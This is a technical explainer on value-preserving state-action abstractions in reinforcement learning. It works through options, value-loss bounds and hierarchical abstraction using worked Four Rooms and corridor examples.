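# Value-preserving state-action abstractions in reinforcement learning

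## How grouped states and longer actions are combined

Reinforcement learning agents learn what to do by acting and collecting rewards, and they rarely need every detail of their surroundings. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the example of a hiker returning to camp, who can think in terms of "west of the river" and "cross the bridge" and ignore the clouds and the placing of each foot. Researchers call such simplifications abstractions. A state abstraction groups situations, and an action abstraction replaces single actions with longer routines. Both make decisions easier, but either can simplify so much that the agent can no longer express the behaviour that would serve it best.

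A state-action abstraction preserves value if an agent using it can still express at least one policy that does about as well as the best policy in the original problem. In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) asked which combinations of grouped states and longer actions have this property. They asked only which policies an agent can express, not which it will learn, although an agent cannot learn a policy that it cannot express.

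### The decision problem

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T and a discount factor γ. At each step the agent observes its state s, takes an action a, receives the reward R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

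A policy π prescribes an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. Its value in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s, \pi\right]$$

The highest value that any policy achieves in s is $V^*(s)$, and it satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\right].$$

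An agent that knows $V^*$ can act optimally by taking an action that achieves this maximum in each state. It needs no memory to do this.

A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns each state of the original problem (each *ground* state) to one abstract state. Abel's dissertation gives the example of a wide, empty hallway with its exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect what it should do, so φ can keep only the distance travelled, which reduces a grid of N × M cells to M abstract states. φ could also map every cell to a single abstract state, since "forward" is the right move everywhere. But that works very badly if a wall with a gap at one side crosses the hallway, because the agent has to follow the same policy in every cell, and always moving forward leaves it stuck against the wall. Choosing moves at random helps only a little, because the agent must use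 the same probabilities in every cell and wander until it happens on the gap.

The usual formalism for longer actions is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option $o$ consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy $\pi_o$ to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. Their example is an option for opening a door, which may start wherever there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops once the door is open. The agent chooses an option, follows its policy until the option stops, and then chooses again.

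Suppose that options replace the single ("primitive") actions, and that the agent's only option takes it to the lower left corner of a grid from any starting point. With one option, every decision is trivially easy. But if the only reward is in the upper right corner, the agent will never collect it, so every state has value zero.

### Why earlier work mostly avoided the problem, and at what cost

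This difficulty does not arise in most earlier studies of options, because they added options to the primitive actions without removing any. The agent can therefore still follow every policy of the original problem, including the optimal ones. Sutton and colleagues designed options to be used this way, and their framework treats a primitive action as an option that lasts exactly one step.

Adding options to an agent's moves makes the search larger. An agent with four moves and four options has eight choices at each decision. Over five decisions, that gives 32,768 possible sequences, compared with 1,024 using moves alone (though five options usually carry the agent much further than five moves do). The agent must also still search the full space of policies, including bad ones.

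Experiments confirm that added options can hurt performance. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, used Four Rooms, the standard test grid in this literature. It has four rooms arranged in a square, separated by walls and connected by narrow doorways, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. In their version, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips sideways otherwise. The agent starts somewhere in the upper left room, and the only reward is at a goal near the lower right corner. One agent learned with only the four moves. Another also had four options, one for reaching each doorway, and learned their policies while it learned the task. Over 50 runs, the agent with options needed many more steps per episode on average.

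Jong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to poor exploration early in learning and doubt that the half-learned options caused it. The result is therefore good evidence that extra options can slow an agent down, but weaker evidence that the number of choices is the reason. In a second experiment, the options sped up learning when the agent received them after 20 episodes with policies already computed from stored experience. But an agent that replayed its stored experience without creating any options improved just as much.

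Abel and colleagues therefore replace the primitive actions with options instead. They exclude the degenerate case in which each option copies one primitive action, since that would restore the whole search space. Without the primitive actions, good behaviour is no longer guaranteed to remain possible, so they need a way to measure how much of it is preserved.

### Options that fit the grouping

The method ties options to the state abstraction φ. Each *φ-relative option* belongs to exactly one abstract state. It can start in any ground state within that abstract state, and it stops exactly when the agent leaves the abstract state. Until then, it can follow any policy. The agent's set of options, $O_\phi$, contains only φ-relative options and must include at least one for each abstract state, so that the agent always has an option to choose.

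In Four Rooms, suppose φ maps each room to one abstract state, with each doorway cell included in one of the two rooms it joins. A φ-relative option can then start anywhere in one room and ends as soon as the agent leaves that room, through any doorway, whether on purpose or by a slip.

Many natural options fail this test. The doorway options of Jong and colleagues can start almost anywhere on the grid and stop only at their own doorway, so they may cross several rooms. An example option in Abel's dissertation fails for a different reason. It runs to a doorway while staying within the lower left room, but it can start only in that room's corner cell.

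With φ fixed, the designer can still choose how many options each room gets and what policy each option follows. Two options per room give 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign one option to each room, and five give 5⁴ = 625. By comparison, a Four Rooms grid with five-by-five rooms and four doorway cells has 104 cells, so the four moves allow 4¹⁰⁴ deterministic policies, a 63-digit number. The abstraction is meant to exclude nearly all of these policies, but it must keep a good one.

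### From an abstract policy to an ordinary one

To compare the survivors with $V^*$, one has to translate a policy over rooms and options back into a policy over cells and moves. This is *grounding*, and for φ-relative options it takes little work:

1. A deterministic abstract policy assigns one option to each abstract state. In Four Rooms it might assign "leave by the upper doorway" to the lower left room, "leave by the right-hand doorway" to the upper left room, and so on.
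2. Any ground state s lies in exactly one abstract state, φ(s).
3. Only one option can be running in s. Options from other abstract states stopped at the boundary, and the abstract policy uses just one option inside φ(s).
4. The agent's action in s is therefore whatever that option's policy prescribes there.

In symbols,

$$\pi(s) = \pi_o(s), \quad \text{where } o \text{ is the option chosen for } \phi(s).$$

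The result is one ordinary Markov policy on the ground MDP. It is Markov because the choice in the first step is deterministic. If the agent tossed a coin between two options on entering a room, its move in a later cell would depend on how the coin had landed as well as on the cell.

Each abstract policy now has a ground policy, and each ground policy has a value in every state. Abel and colleagues define the *value loss* of the pair as

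$$L(\phi, O_\phi) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{s}\, \left[V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right],$$

where π ranges over the ground policies that the abstraction can express. For each such policy, find the state in which it falls furthest short of the optimum; then take the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest. A loss of zero means that some expressible policy is optimal from every state.

As an example of value loss, suppose the grid of 104 cells has each doorway in the middle of its wall, moves never slip, γ = 0.9, and the move that reaches the goal in the upper right corner has a reward of 1. Suppose also that the other three rooms have optimal options, and that the two doorway cells of the lower left room belong to the rooms beyond. The lower left room has two options, "leave by the right-hand doorway" and "leave by the upper doorway", each by the shortest path. From the cell just inside the right-hand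 doorway, the goal is 14 moves away by that doorway and 18 by the other. If the agent always leaves by the upper doorway, the value of this cell is 0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.167 instead of 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.254, a shortfall of about 0.087. No other cell has a larger shortfall. If the agent always leaves by the right-hand doorway, the cell just inside the upper doorway has the same shortfall, because the grid is symmetrical. The value loss is therefore 0.087, about a third of that cell's optimal value.

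At least one of the two options is optimal in every cell of the room, but the loss is still positive because the abstract policy cannot choose between them based on the cell. A single option with the policy "leave by the nearer doorway" would reduce the loss to zero.

### What the restriction buys and what it gives up

Measuring value loss requires a single value for each ground state, but with arbitrary options a state may not have one. If either of two options might be running in a cell, the agent may arrive there partway through the first, partway through the second, or just as an option has ended and it must choose again. Its next moves and expected reward can differ across the three cases. Sutton and colleagues had already observed that a policy over options will rarely be Markov at the level of primitive actions if any option lasts longer than one step, since the next action depends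 on which option the agent is following.

"Ill defined" is perhaps slightly too strong. Sutton and colleagues do give such a policy a value in each state, by assuming that the agent chooses a new option there. One could subtract that value from $V^*$ and call the difference a loss. But this loss would apply only when the agent is choosing an option, not when it passes through the same state partway through one. With φ-relative options and a deterministic choice among them, the value is the same in both cases.

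Restricting options to φ-relative ones rules out behaviour that depends on history. Sutton and colleagues allow an option to time out if it has not reached its target after a certain number of steps. A φ-relative option cannot do this, because it stops only on leaving its abstract state. It also cannot stop at a landmark in the middle of a room to let the agent choose again, unless φ divides the room more finely. Abel (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper, lists the restriction among the limitations and calls history-dependent policies a major source of the power of options. The restriction does not lower the best achievable value, since a finite MDP always has an optimal policy that needs no memory. But it can matter when the agent has only a few imperfect options and could do better by switching partway.

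Abel and colleagues start with the state abstraction φ. The post also mentions the opposite order, starting with a set of skills and deriving the state abstraction from them.

Despite that order, the outcome can depend more on the options than on φ. The agent chooses among options by looking only at the abstract state, but the chosen option's policy takes ground states as input. If all 104 cells of Four Rooms are merged into one abstract state, and its only option follows the optimal policy of the original problem, grounding returns that optimal policy and the value loss is exactly zero. Abel's dissertation uses an abstraction of this size, with one state and one action, as its example of a problem that is trivial to plan in but need not preserve anything worthwhile. How much value such an abstraction preserves depends entirely on the option's policy.

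The knowledge is therefore in the options, not in φ. The blog post draws the same conclusion, but suggests that φ still matters because it fixes the region each option has to cover, and so may determine how hard the option's policy is to learn. Finding one option for the whole grid is as hard as solving the original problem, while finding an option for one room is a smaller task. In practice, an agent's options will be only roughly right, and the bounds of Abel and colleagues state how much value the agent can lose through their errors.

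## When near-optimal behaviour survives: the conditions and their bounds

The *optimal option* of a group of states follows the optimal policy of the original problem until the agent leaves the group. Abel and colleagues proved four upper bounds on the value loss, each using a different measure of how far the agent's options are from the optimal ones. Each bound falls to zero as its measure of error does, but some are so loose that they are hard to use.

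### Options of nearly optimal value

For a state s and an option o that can start there, let $Q^*(s,o)$ be the expected discounted reward if the agent runs o until it leaves the group and acts optimally from then on. The optimal option achieves $V^*(s)$ on this measure, and no option exceeds it. The condition is that each group has at least one option o with

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,o) \le \varepsilon_Q \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in the group.}$$

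The value loss is then at most

$$L(\phi, O_\phi) \le \frac{\varepsilon_Q}{1-\gamma}.$$

The error $\varepsilon_Q$ accounts for the value lost by taking one imperfect option and then behaving optimally. An agent restricted to the abstraction will take one imperfect option after another, so the proof has to add up the losses.

It does this with a summary of each option called the multi-time model, which comes from Sutton and colleagues. One part, $R_o(s)$, is the expected discounted reward that the agent collects while o runs from s. The other part is

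$$T_o(s' \mid s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \gamma^n\, P(s', n \mid s, o),$$

where $P(s', n \mid s, o)$ is the probability that o, started in s, stops in s′ after exactly n steps. These numbers are not ordinary probabilities, because they shrink as the option takes longer. Over all s′ they add up to at most γ, since every option takes at least one step. In these terms, $Q^*(s,o) = R_o(s) + \sum_{s'} T_o(s' \mid s)\,V^*(s')$.

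Now let μ be the abstract policy that chooses the good option in each group, and let $Q_t(s)$ be the value of running t + 1 options chosen by μ and acting optimally afterwards. The claim is that

$$V^*(s) - Q_t(s) \le \varepsilon_Q\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^t).$$

For t = 0 this is just the condition. Suppose it holds for some t. With o as the option that μ chooses in s, adding and subtracting $\sum_{s'} T_o(s' \mid s)V^*(s')$ gives

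$$V^*(s) - Q_{t+1}(s) = \left[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,o)\right] + \sum_{s'} T_o(s' \mid s)\left[V^*(s') - Q_t(s')\right].$$

The first bracket is at most $\varepsilon_Q$. The sum is at most γ times the bound already proved for t, because the weights add up to at most γ. Adding these two bounds proves the claim for t + 1. As t grows, $Q_t$ approaches the value of following μ forever, and the series approaches $\varepsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)$.

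### A corridor with two rooms

A small example shows how loose the bound can be. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, with cells 1 to 3 grouped as room A and cells 4 and 5 as room B. Beyond cell 5 is a goal, in its own group, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can move left, move right or stay, moves never fail, and γ = 0.9. The reward comes one step after the agent reaches the goal, so the optimal values fall from 0.9 in cell 5 to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.5905 in cell 1.

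Each room has one option, which moves right with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays. Under this option, each cell's value is 0.81/0.91 ≈ 0.890 times the next cell's value, instead of 0.9 times. From cell 1, running the option through room A and then acting optimally is worth 0.890³ × 0.81 ≈ 0.571, which is 0.019 below the optimum. No other cell has a larger gap, so $\varepsilon_Q$ ≈ 0.019 and the bound is about 0.19. The true loss is largest in cell 1, where the agent gets 0.890⁵ ≈ 0.5588 instead of 0.5905. This loss of 0.032 is about a sixth of the bound.

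The bound is loose for two reasons. First, the proof allows for an infinite sequence of imperfect options, while this agent uses only two before it reaches the goal. Keeping only the first two terms of the series would reduce the bound to 0.037. Second, the proof discounts by only one step per option, however long the option runs. In the corridor, the loss in room B comes at least three steps after the agent leaves cell 1, so its weight should be about 0.705 rather than 0.9.

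This second reason matters more in a problem without an end. If the corridor were an endless row of three-cell rooms, each adding a loss of 0.019 measured from its entrance, the total loss from an entrance would be 0.019/(1 − 0.705) ≈ 0.065, about a third of 0.19. The general proof cannot use the multi-step discount, because an agent may start or enter beside an exit and leave after one step. Abel and colleagues mention earlier work on planning by Mann and Mannor that avoids this problem by assuming options that run for a guaranteed number of steps.

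### Why the value condition is also necessary

A sufficient condition might be much stronger than good behaviour requires, so Abel and colleagues also proved a necessary condition (Theorem 2). If the value loss is at most η, then for every state in every group there is an option o with $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,o) \le \eta$.

The theorem as worded is rather weak because it lets the option differ from state to state. The lower left room of Four Rooms, with its two doorway options, satisfies its condition with η = 0, but the value loss there was 0.087.

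The proof gives something stronger. Take the best abstract policy μ, and let o be the single option it chooses in the group of s. Then

$$V^*(s) \ge Q^*(s,o) \ge V^{\mu}(s) \ge V^*(s) - \eta.$$

The middle inequality holds because acting optimally after o is at least as good as continuing with μ. So the same option o is within η of the optimum in *every* state of the group, which is exactly the sufficient condition with $\varepsilon_Q = \eta$. If $\varepsilon_Q$ stands for the smallest error for which the condition holds, then

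$$\varepsilon_Q \le L(\phi, O_\phi) \le \frac{\varepsilon_Q}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the corridor, the inequality is 0.019 ≤ 0.032 ≤ 0.19. The necessary and sufficient conditions therefore differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which can't be removed in general because the loss can equal either bound. If only one room has an imperfect option and the agent never returns to it, the loss equals $\varepsilon_Q$. If every option lasts one step and falls short of optimal by $\varepsilon_Q$, and the agent continues forever, the loss equals $\varepsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)$.

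This is the most informative of the paper's results about a single level of abstraction. But checking the condition requires knowing $V^*$, and anyone who knows $V^*$ has already solved the problem.

### Options that behave like the optimal ones

The next two conditions compare what options do, without asking directly what the outcome is worth. (They still refer to the optimal option, so they do not escape the need for knowledge about optimal behaviour.)

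One condition uses the multi-time model. Each group must have an option o whose expected reward $R_o(s)$ differs from that of the optimal option by at most $\varepsilon_R$, and whose $T_o(s' \mid s)$ differs by at most $\varepsilon_T$, for every starting state s in the group and every stopping state s′. Let |S| be the number of ground states and RMax the largest reward, with no rewards below zero. No state is worth more than RMax/(1−γ), so

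$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,o) \le \varepsilon_R + |S|\,\varepsilon_T\,\frac{\text{RMax}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side can serve as $\varepsilon_Q$, and dividing it by 1−γ bounds the loss. The paper's main theorem gives the result in a slightly weaker form:

$$L(\phi, O_\phi) \le \frac{\varepsilon_R + |S|\,\varepsilon_T\,\text{RMax}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The appendix has the sharper version, in which $\varepsilon_R$ is multiplied by only one factor of 1/(1−γ). The blog post by Abel and colleagues prints the formula with 1−γ unsquared, but an example below shows that this is an error.

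The factor |S| makes this bound weak in large problems, but it is mostly avoidable. An option can stop only in the cells just outside its group, so both models are zero for all other cells. Each room in the 104-cell Four Rooms grid has two such exits, so the same proof works with 2 in place of 104.

The other condition compares stopping times. Each group must have an option for which the probability of stopping in state s′ after exactly k steps differs from that of the optimal option by at most τ, for every s, s′ and k. Abel and colleagues took the idea from work by Nachum and colleagues on hierarchies, and their bound is

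$$L(\phi, O_\phi) \le \frac{\tau\,\gamma\,|S|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

It applies only to goal-based problems, where the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching a goal state and nothing elsewhere, the episode ends at the goal, and each goal has its own group. Outside the goals, options collect no reward and differ only in $T_o$. A difference of τ at every k adds up to at most $\tau(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \tau\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ for each stopping state. No state has a value above 1, so $\varepsilon_Q$ is at most |S| times this amount. Substituting this into the value bound limits the loss in value.

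Both conditions give very loose bounds in the corridor, which has six states including the goal. No state has a value above 1, but the bound from the model error ($\varepsilon_T$ ≈ 0.024) is about 14, and the bound from stopping times is about 146. From cell 1, the optimal option always leaves room A after three steps, while the imperfect one does so with probability 0.729, so τ = 0.271. Even small delays can greatly increase τ. An option that always left exactly one step late would have τ = 1, the largest possible error, but its $T_o$ from cell 1 would be only 0.073 too low.

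### A tighter bound from overlapping probabilities

The bound for similar models has a close relative in the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration. The lemma concerns an agent that follows one policy in two MDPs with slightly different rewards and transitions, typically the real problem and a learned model of it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$, and the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities add up to at most $\varepsilon_T$, then the two values differ by at most

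$$\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed why the standard simulation lemma bound is loose. The usual proof adds the same transition error at every step, so the total eventually exceeds the largest possible error. With $\varepsilon_T$ = 0.02, for example, the estimated L1 distance between the model's state distribution and the true one is 4 after 200 steps, but the L1 distance between two probability distributions can never exceed 2.

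An alternative is to track how much the two distributions overlap. After one step, they share at least $1-\varepsilon_T/2$ of their probability. Each further step removes at most a fraction $\varepsilon_T/2$ of the probability they still share, so after $t$ steps they share at least $(1-\varepsilon_T/2)^t$. This bound shrinks towards zero but never goes below it.

The same argument works for φ-relative options, with one adjustment. The numbers $T_o(s' \mid s)$ add up to different totals for different options, so Lobel and Parr add an artificial state, worth nothing, that absorbs whatever is missing from γ. Their improved bound is

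$$L(\phi, O_\phi) \le \frac{\text{RMax}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\text{RMax}-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma+(|S|-1)\,\varepsilon_T}.$$

The count is |S| − 1 because an option cannot stop in the state where it started.

A shortened version of the argument shows where the gain comes from. Let E be the largest loss over all states, let VMax = RMax/(1−γ), and let δ = (|S|−1)$\varepsilon_T$. Compare an agent that runs the optimal option with one that runs its substitute. During the option, the second agent loses at most $\varepsilon_R$. In the worst case the two disagree about where they stop on a discounted probability of δ, and there the second agent loses at most VMax. On the remaining γ − δ they stop in the same state, and the loss from there is at most E. Therefore

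$$E \le \varepsilon_R + \delta\,\text{VMax} + (\gamma - \delta)\,E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E \le \frac{\varepsilon_R + \delta\,\text{VMax}}{1-\gamma+\delta}.$$

This is Lobel and Parr's formula, rearranged. The older proof has γE in place of (γ − δ)E, so it counts the disputed probability twice.

With 100 states, γ = 0.95, RMax = 1, $\varepsilon_R$ = 0 and $\varepsilon_T$ = 0.001, the old bound is 40, which is useless because no policy can be worth more than 20. The new bound is 20 − 1/0.149 ≈ 13.3.

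The new bound is also the best possible, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. Every optimal option gives a reward of 1 and leads to each of the other 99 states with discounted probability 0.95/99. Every substitute gives the same reward, but each of its discounted probabilities is lower by 0.001. With the substitutes, the agent's value satisfies V = 1 + 0.851V, so V ≈ 6.7 instead of 20, a loss of 13.3. The formula in the blog post gives a maximum loss of only 2, which confirms that it is missing a factor.

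In the corridor, the new formula lowers the bound for similar models from 14 to 5.4, which is still above any achievable value. Most of the remaining excess comes from |S| and VMax. If one counts only each room's single exit and uses 1 as the highest value, the same argument gives a bound of 0.19, about as good as the one from the value condition.

### Approximate homomorphisms

The last condition comes from a different line of work that looks for a smaller MDP that behaves like the original. Ravindran and Barto's *Approximate Homomorphisms* illustrates this with a grid that is symmetrical about a diagonal. Going east in one cell is equivalent to going north in its mirror image, so one abstract state can stand for both cells, and one abstract action for both moves. An MDP homomorphism is a mapping of this kind in which equivalent moves have the same expected reward and the same probability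 of leading to each abstract state.

In an approximate homomorphism, the smaller MDP uses weighted averages of rewards and transitions that are only similar. Two numbers measure the error. $K_r$ is the largest difference between the reward of a ground action and that of its abstract counterpart. $K_p$ is the largest total difference between their probabilities of moving to each group. With errors of at most $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$, the bound as Abel and colleagues use it is

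$$L(\phi, O_\phi) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_r + \frac{\gamma\,\text{RMax}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_p}{2}\right).$$

The bound is loose even where the method fits well. Ravindran and Barto consider a case where the move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and its mirror image with probability 0.8. Averaging the two gives $K_p$ = 0.1, and with γ = 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the bound is 9. They note that the policy from the smaller MDP may still be exactly optimal, because optimality only requires ranking the actions correctly.

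To connect this with options, Abel and colleagues give each group a single abstract action, the option that the abstract policy chooses there, and map every ground action in the group to it. The averages are based only on the actions the option takes, but the errors are still maxima over all ground actions, including those the option never takes.

In the corridor, a test the paper does not include, the bound is large even though the true loss is zero. In cell 3, "right" leads to room B and "left" leads to room A, each with certainty, and a single abstract action has to represent both. The two actions' distributions over rooms differ by 2, so whatever the average is, at least one of them is 1 or more away from it. Hence $\varepsilon_p$ ≥ 1, and the bound is at least 20 × 9 × ½ = 90, even if the options are perfect. In cell 4, "left" leads back to room A, where a perfect option never goes,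 so $\varepsilon_p$ = 2 and the bound is 180.

Choosing different rooms or weights would not fix this. If every action in a state is close to the same abstract action, then all actions in that state have nearly the same value, and the bound covers the worst policy as well as the best. An agent that stays in cell 5 forever loses 0.9, so any bound of this kind must be at least 0.9. The condition can hold with a small error only in problems where the agent's actions hardly matter. Checking only the actions that the option takes would not help, since an option that always stays put would then have zero error but earn no reward.

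Ravindran and Barto's original definition avoids this defect because it compares each ground action with its own counterpart. "Left" and "right" can remain separate abstract actions. If every cell is its own group, the corridor maps onto itself with zero error, while the version for options still gives 180.

But the two rooms also fail the original definition, which compares single steps. No single step from cell 1 leaves room A, while "right" in cell 3 does, so merging the two cells again forces an error of at least 1. Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) point out in *Realizable Abstractions* that homomorphisms mainly capture symmetries and irrelevant features of the state. Grouping cells that lie at different distances from the door relies on neither, and φ-relative options are useful for this kind of group.

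## Several levels of abstraction, and what the experiments show

The bounds so far cover a single layer of groups and options over the ground problem. A large problem may need more than one layer. A building, for example, has floors and wings as well as rooms. Abel and colleagues therefore stack their construction, so that the groups at one level become the states of the next.

### Stacking the pairs

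A hierarchy of depth n has n state abstractions and n sets of options. The abstraction φ₁ maps ground states to level-1 states, φ₂ maps level-1 states to level-2 states, and so on. The options at every level are φ-relative. Level-1 option policies choose ground actions, and policies at each higher level choose options from the level below.

In Four Rooms, φ₂ could merge the two left-hand rooms into one level-2 state and the two right-hand rooms into another. A level-2 option for the left half might then move the agent out of the lower left room by the upper doorway and out of the upper left room by the right-hand doorway. The option ends when the agent enters the right half.

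Grounding works as before, one level at a time. The agent's cell determines its room, and the room determines its half. The top policy picks an option for the half, that option picks one for the room, and the room's option picks the move. Every deterministic policy at the top therefore gives one ordinary Markov policy over cells and moves. The value loss of the hierarchy, $L(H_n)$, is defined as before, with these Markov policies as the candidates. This standard is stricter than *recursive optimality*, which is common in hierarchical reinforcement learning and only requires each subtask's policy to be the best given the policies of the subtasks below it.

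Each level also has its own rewards and transitions. Abel and colleagues compute them by averaging the options' multi-time models over the states in each group, with weights that the designer chooses. A level-i policy therefore has a value $V_i$ in this averaged problem, which can differ from its value in the ground problem.

### Two assumptions and a bound

The bound for hierarchies rests on two assumptions. *Consistency* limits how much a policy's value changes between adjacent levels. For every level i, every policy $\pi_i$ at that level and every ground state,

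$$\left|V_{i-1}^{\pi_i^{\downarrow}} - V_i^{\pi_i}\right| \le \kappa,$$

where $\pi_i^{\downarrow}$ is the same policy translated down one level.

Let $\pi_i^{\diamond}$ be the level-i policy that loses the least value in the ground problem. *Matching* requires that some policy at level i + 1, translated down one level, has a value within ℓ of the value of $\pi_i^{\diamond}$ in every level-i state.

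With these assumptions, Theorem 3 of the paper gives

$$L(H_n) \le n(\kappa + \ell).$$

The proof for two levels has four steps. In it, ℓ denotes the value loss of the lowest pair, which can be obtained from any of the single-level conditions.

1. The best level-1 policy, $\pi_1^{\diamond}$, is within ℓ of $V^*$ in the ground problem.
2. Its value at level 1 differs from its ground value by at most κ.
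3. Some level-2 policy, translated to level 1, is within ℓ of $\pi_1^{\diamond}$ there.
4. Translating that policy the rest of the way to the ground changes its value by at most κ.

The four gaps add up to 2(κ + ℓ).

Abel and colleagues print only this case and state that induction covers deeper hierarchies. Carrying out the induction, which the paper does not do, gives a larger constant. At three levels, the starting point is $\pi_2^{\diamond}$, which loses at most 2ℓ + 2κ in the ground problem. But the matching assumption compares values at level 2. The proof therefore has to carry the value of $\pi_2^{\diamond}$ up two levels, at a cost of 2κ, switch to a level-3 policy, at a cost of ℓ, and carry that policy's value back down two levels, for another 2κ. The total is 3ℓ + 6κ. In general, the step from level i to level i + 1 costs ℓ + 2iκ, so

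$$L(H_n) \le n\ell + n(n-1)\kappa.$$

With κ = 0.01 and ℓ = 0.02, the printed argument gives a loss bound of 0.12 for three levels, while the theorem's formula gives 0.09. For ten levels, the bounds are 1.1 and 0.3. The theorem may still be true, but the argument establishes its constant only up to two levels, so the paper's claim that losses grow linearly with depth lacks a proof.

Growth would be linear again if we instead assumed that each level can match the particular policy already picked at the level below, even if that policy does not have the smallest ground loss. We could then go up the hierarchy once and down once in the argument, for a total of nℓ + 2(n − 1)κ, which is 0.10 at three levels and 0.38 at ten.

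### How plausible the assumptions are

Abel and colleagues "strongly suspect" that both assumptions hold for the right abstractions, options and averaging, but they do not prove it. As evidence, they cite a similar consistency claim that Abel and others had proved for approximate state abstractions, and the resemblance between matching and their own single-level theorem.

Consistency is a strong assumption for groups like rooms. A group has only one value at its own level, so all its members must have nearly the same value one level down. The five-cell corridor from the previous section violates this assumption even with perfect options. The cells of room A have values of 0.590, 0.656 and 0.729, so any single value for the room is off by at least 0.069 for some cell. If the averaging gives each cell equal weight, room A has a level-1 value of 0.695 and κ is 0.105. A second level would then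 add 0.21 to the bound through κ alone, even though the true value loss is zero.

Larger rooms make this worse because their cells differ more in distance from the goal. Consistency suits groups of states that already have similar values, and the cells of a room usually do not.

### Comparing values only where the agent enters

In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone and colleagues replaced consistency with a condition on the states in which the agent enters a group. The designer supplies a separate abstract decision process with its own actions, rewards, transitions and discount factor $\bar\gamma \le \gamma$. In this process, what happens next can depend on the previous group as well as the current one, because an agent that enters a room from the north may need far longer to reach the south door than one that enters from the east.

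For an action in group b, entered from a given neighbour, the abstract process predicts the discounted reward $\tilde V$ that the agent collects before leaving. It also predicts a discounted probability $\tilde p(b')$ of leaving for each other group b′. The action is *(α, β)-realizable* if a single φ-relative option satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\left[\tilde V - V_o(s)\right] \le \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\gamma)\left[\tilde p(b') - p_o(b' \mid s)\right] \le \beta$$

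for every other group b′ and every state s in which the agent can enter b from that neighbour. Here $V_o$ and $p_o$ are the option's true reward and discounted exit probabilities. The inequalities are one-sided, so an option may do better than the abstract process predicts.

In the corridor, the spread of values within room A is now harmless. An agent coming from room B always enters at cell 3, and if every episode begins in cell 1, that is the only other entry. The abstract process can assign a discounted probability of reaching room B of 0.9 from cell 3 and 0.729 from cell 1, and perfect options achieve both exactly.

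Some groupings of states still fail. Cipollone and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent can enter a group from the same neighbouring group at two places, one 11 steps from the exit and the other 21. With γ = 0.95, the discounted exit probabilities are 0.57 and 0.34. If the abstract process predicts 0.6 for both, even the best option from the farther entry falls 0.26 short of the prediction. Remembering the previous group does not help, because it is the same for both entries. The designer has to lower the prediction or divide the states differently.

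Lowering every prediction would make any abstraction realizable, since an abstract process that predicts nothing is never wrong in the forbidden direction. The guarantee therefore also requires the abstraction to be *admissible*: for every φ-relative option, some abstract action must predict at least as much reward and at least as high an exit probability to each group. If both conditions hold, carrying out the optimal abstract policy loses at most

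$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\beta\,|\bar S|}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar\gamma)},$$

where $|\bar S|$ is the number of groups. The number of ground states does not appear, and the ground problem may even be infinite. Another advantage is that the designer can state the requirement for each group separately, without knowing $V^*$.

The bound is strict in practice, though. With four groups, γ = $\bar\gamma$ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, no policy has a value above 20. Even with α = 0, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if the exit probabilities fall short of the predictions by no more than about 0.0006.

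A smaller $\bar\gamma$ would loosen the requirement and shorten the planning horizon. But Cipollone and colleagues show that an admissible abstraction cannot have $\bar\gamma < \gamma$ if some option leaves a group one step after entering it. In a grid where moves never fail, an agent that has just walked into a room can always step back out. Ordinary rooms therefore don't allow a $\bar\gamma$ smaller than $\gamma$, even if every useful option crosses the whole room.

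Cipollone and colleagues also give a learning algorithm, RARL, which plans in the abstract process and follows the resulting policy in the ground problem. When the agent reaches a group for which it has no suitable option yet, a separate learner searches for one that maximises reward inside the group, subject to a minimum discounted probability of leaving for each neighbouring group. RARL stores the option this learner finds. If the option yields much less reward than the abstract process predicted, RARL lowers the prediction and plans again. Predictions that are too high therefore lead the agent towards groups it has not yet learned to cross.

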